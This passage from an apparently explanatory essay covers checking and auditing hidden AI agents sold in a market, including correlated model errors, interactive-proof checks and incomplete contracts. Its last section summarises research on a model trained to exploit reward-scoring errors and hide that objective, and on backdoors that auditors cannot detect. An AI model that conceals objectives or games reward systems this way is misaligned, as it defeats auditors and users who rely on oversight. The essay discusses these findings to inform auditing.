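Paying only for good plans keeps the reliable sellers in the market, but the unreliable ones still earn more because their attempts are cheap. The $10 forfeit drives the unreliable sellers out, and the wholesaler doesn't need to know anything about either kind of seller in advance.

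The argument is therefore strongest for work that nobody can check soon after delivery, which is also where the trust layer is weakest. Mittal accepts that the problem may have no protocol-level solution if nobody can build credible tests or if sellers can return under a new name. Hiding the model also means that, without a process claim, only the seller knows when it has changed the model and the old evidence should expire.

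### Agents that fail together

A buyer who can't check an answer might ask three agents and accept what at least two of them say. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause that affects all three at once, that rises to about 5.8%.

Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

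Agents in a market may be even more alike, because many sellers build on the same few models. If three hidden agents all send the question to one provider's model, asking them is much like asking that model three times. The buyer can't see this from the agents' cards, and the sellers may not know that they share a model.

Naming the underlying model would help, and it usually reveals less than disclosing the prompts or tools would. But the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that different models can still make the same errors. A buyer can measure this overlap directly without learning anything about the implementations. Suppose it sends two agents the same 1,000 questions with known answers, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both agents would be wrong on about ten of the same questions. If both are wrong on sixty, the second agent's agreement adds very little evidence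 that an answer is correct. Part of any overlap may come from questions that are hard for every agent, but that doesn't make their agreement more informative to the buyer.

This test also needs questions with known answers, so it has to use ones similar to those the buyer can't check. Where possible, the second opinion should come from something that works differently, such as a route solver, a database lookup or a person with experience of the job.

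### Advice, research and other tasks without a checker

Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent whether to open a second depot. No program can decide whether the advice is good. The wholesaler can ask the agent for reasons and check those, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out when such checks justify accepting a claim from a model that nobody can inspect. There are four main conditions:

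- The claim is definitely true or false.
- If it is false, each check has a known minimum chance d of exposing the error, whatever the model says in reply.
- The person carries out each check correctly with a known minimum probability e.
- Enough checks fit into the time available.

A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − de, and n checks with probability at most (1 − de)ⁿ. The paper's main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser draws one at random for each check. If the schedule has a single conflict, d = 1/100. With e = 0.9, the organiser then needs 332 checks to keep the chance of accepting the schedule to at most 5%.

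At that length, going through the list in order would be better. Two complete passes take 200 checks and miss a single conflict at most 1% of the time, provided the organiser's chance of error on each check is at most one in ten, regardless of what happened on earlier checks. Random checks save work when a false claim has to violate many requirements at once, as in Freivalds's test for a product of two tables. The paper compares five such tests with doing the multiplication by hand. Under its assumptions about human error, the five tests accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, but they are slightly more likely than the full multiplication to reject a correct product.

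Nobody has yet tested with people whether these conditions hold, but the paper reports simulations in which a second language model questions the first and decides whether to accept its answer.

| Questions | Model that answered and model that checked | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
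| Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. It may have lacked the knowledge to question the parts that mattered. A buyer that hires an agent because it lacks expertise in a task risks the same failure. The buyer can measure this risk by first asking the agent about similar cases with known answers.

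The paper excludes contested judgements, creative work and questions about how a program behaves on every input. For the depot, the wholesaler can check the rents, distances and arithmetic, but not the central judgement of whether customers in the new area will stay loyal.

Starting in the late 1980s, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied contracts for such cases, where both sides can see whether the work was good but neither can prove it to a court. A contract can't make payment depend on something a court can't verify, so it remains incomplete. It then matters a lot who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

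A seller that hides its implementation keeps most of those rights, and this can discourage the buyer from useful effort. Suppose the wholesaler could spend $2,000 correcting its records of unloading times, which would let the hidden planner save it $3,000 during the next contract. The corrections are useful only with this planner, and no contract could define in advance what counts as a good correction. At renewal, the seller can threaten to stop working for the wholesaler. If the two sides then split the $3,000 equally, the wholesaler gets $1,500, which is $500 less than the corrections cost, so it never makes them.

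The contract could instead let the wholesaler keep using the planner at the old price, for instance through a copy held by a third party. The wholesaler would then keep the full $3,000 and make the corrections. But the seller would have less reason to improve the planner, because it couldn't charge for the improvement. Hart and Moore's theory suggests giving control to the side whose effort matters more. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole later objected that parties who can foresee what the deal will be worth to them can often write a contract that gives both a reason to report truthfully what they saw. Such contracts are hard to design when nobody can describe how the agent will fail next.

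When buying advice, the wholesaler benefits from the right to pay in stages and stop after any of them, to see the sources and calculations behind the recommendation, and to show them to another adviser. These rights don't prove that the advice is good, but they limit how much the wholesaler loses if it isn't. The seller can keep its model private but has to reveal part of its method.

### What an auditor gains from looking inside

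In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than send questions and read answers. With access to the model's weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also examine parts of the model separately, and train it a little further to see whether it has abilities it normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

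*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, supports this view. Researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three with access to the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate how often deeper access helps, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

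Developers object that weights and training methods are their most valuable secrets, and that each additional person with access could leak them. Some also cite safety. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) omits the model's size, training method and data because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. A leaked model can be misused, so the objection isn't only commercial.

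Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can examine a model without taking a copy away. The developer can let the auditor run analysis programs on the developer's machines, give it access in a secure room, and hold it to a confidentiality agreement. The developer has to count the results against its leakage budget. The auditor needs a commitment and a process claim to know that the model in the secure room is the one that serves customers.

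Deeper access also has limits that no safeguard removes. The second result of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describes classifiers whose backdoors stay hidden from an auditor who has everything except the secret key. Auditors also still can't interpret most of what a large model's weights do. An inspection is more likely to settle factual questions, such as where the data came from, which services the agent calls, and which failures the developer already knew about. Outside-the-box access is enough to answer most of these, and the seller may be able to grant it without showing anyone the weights.
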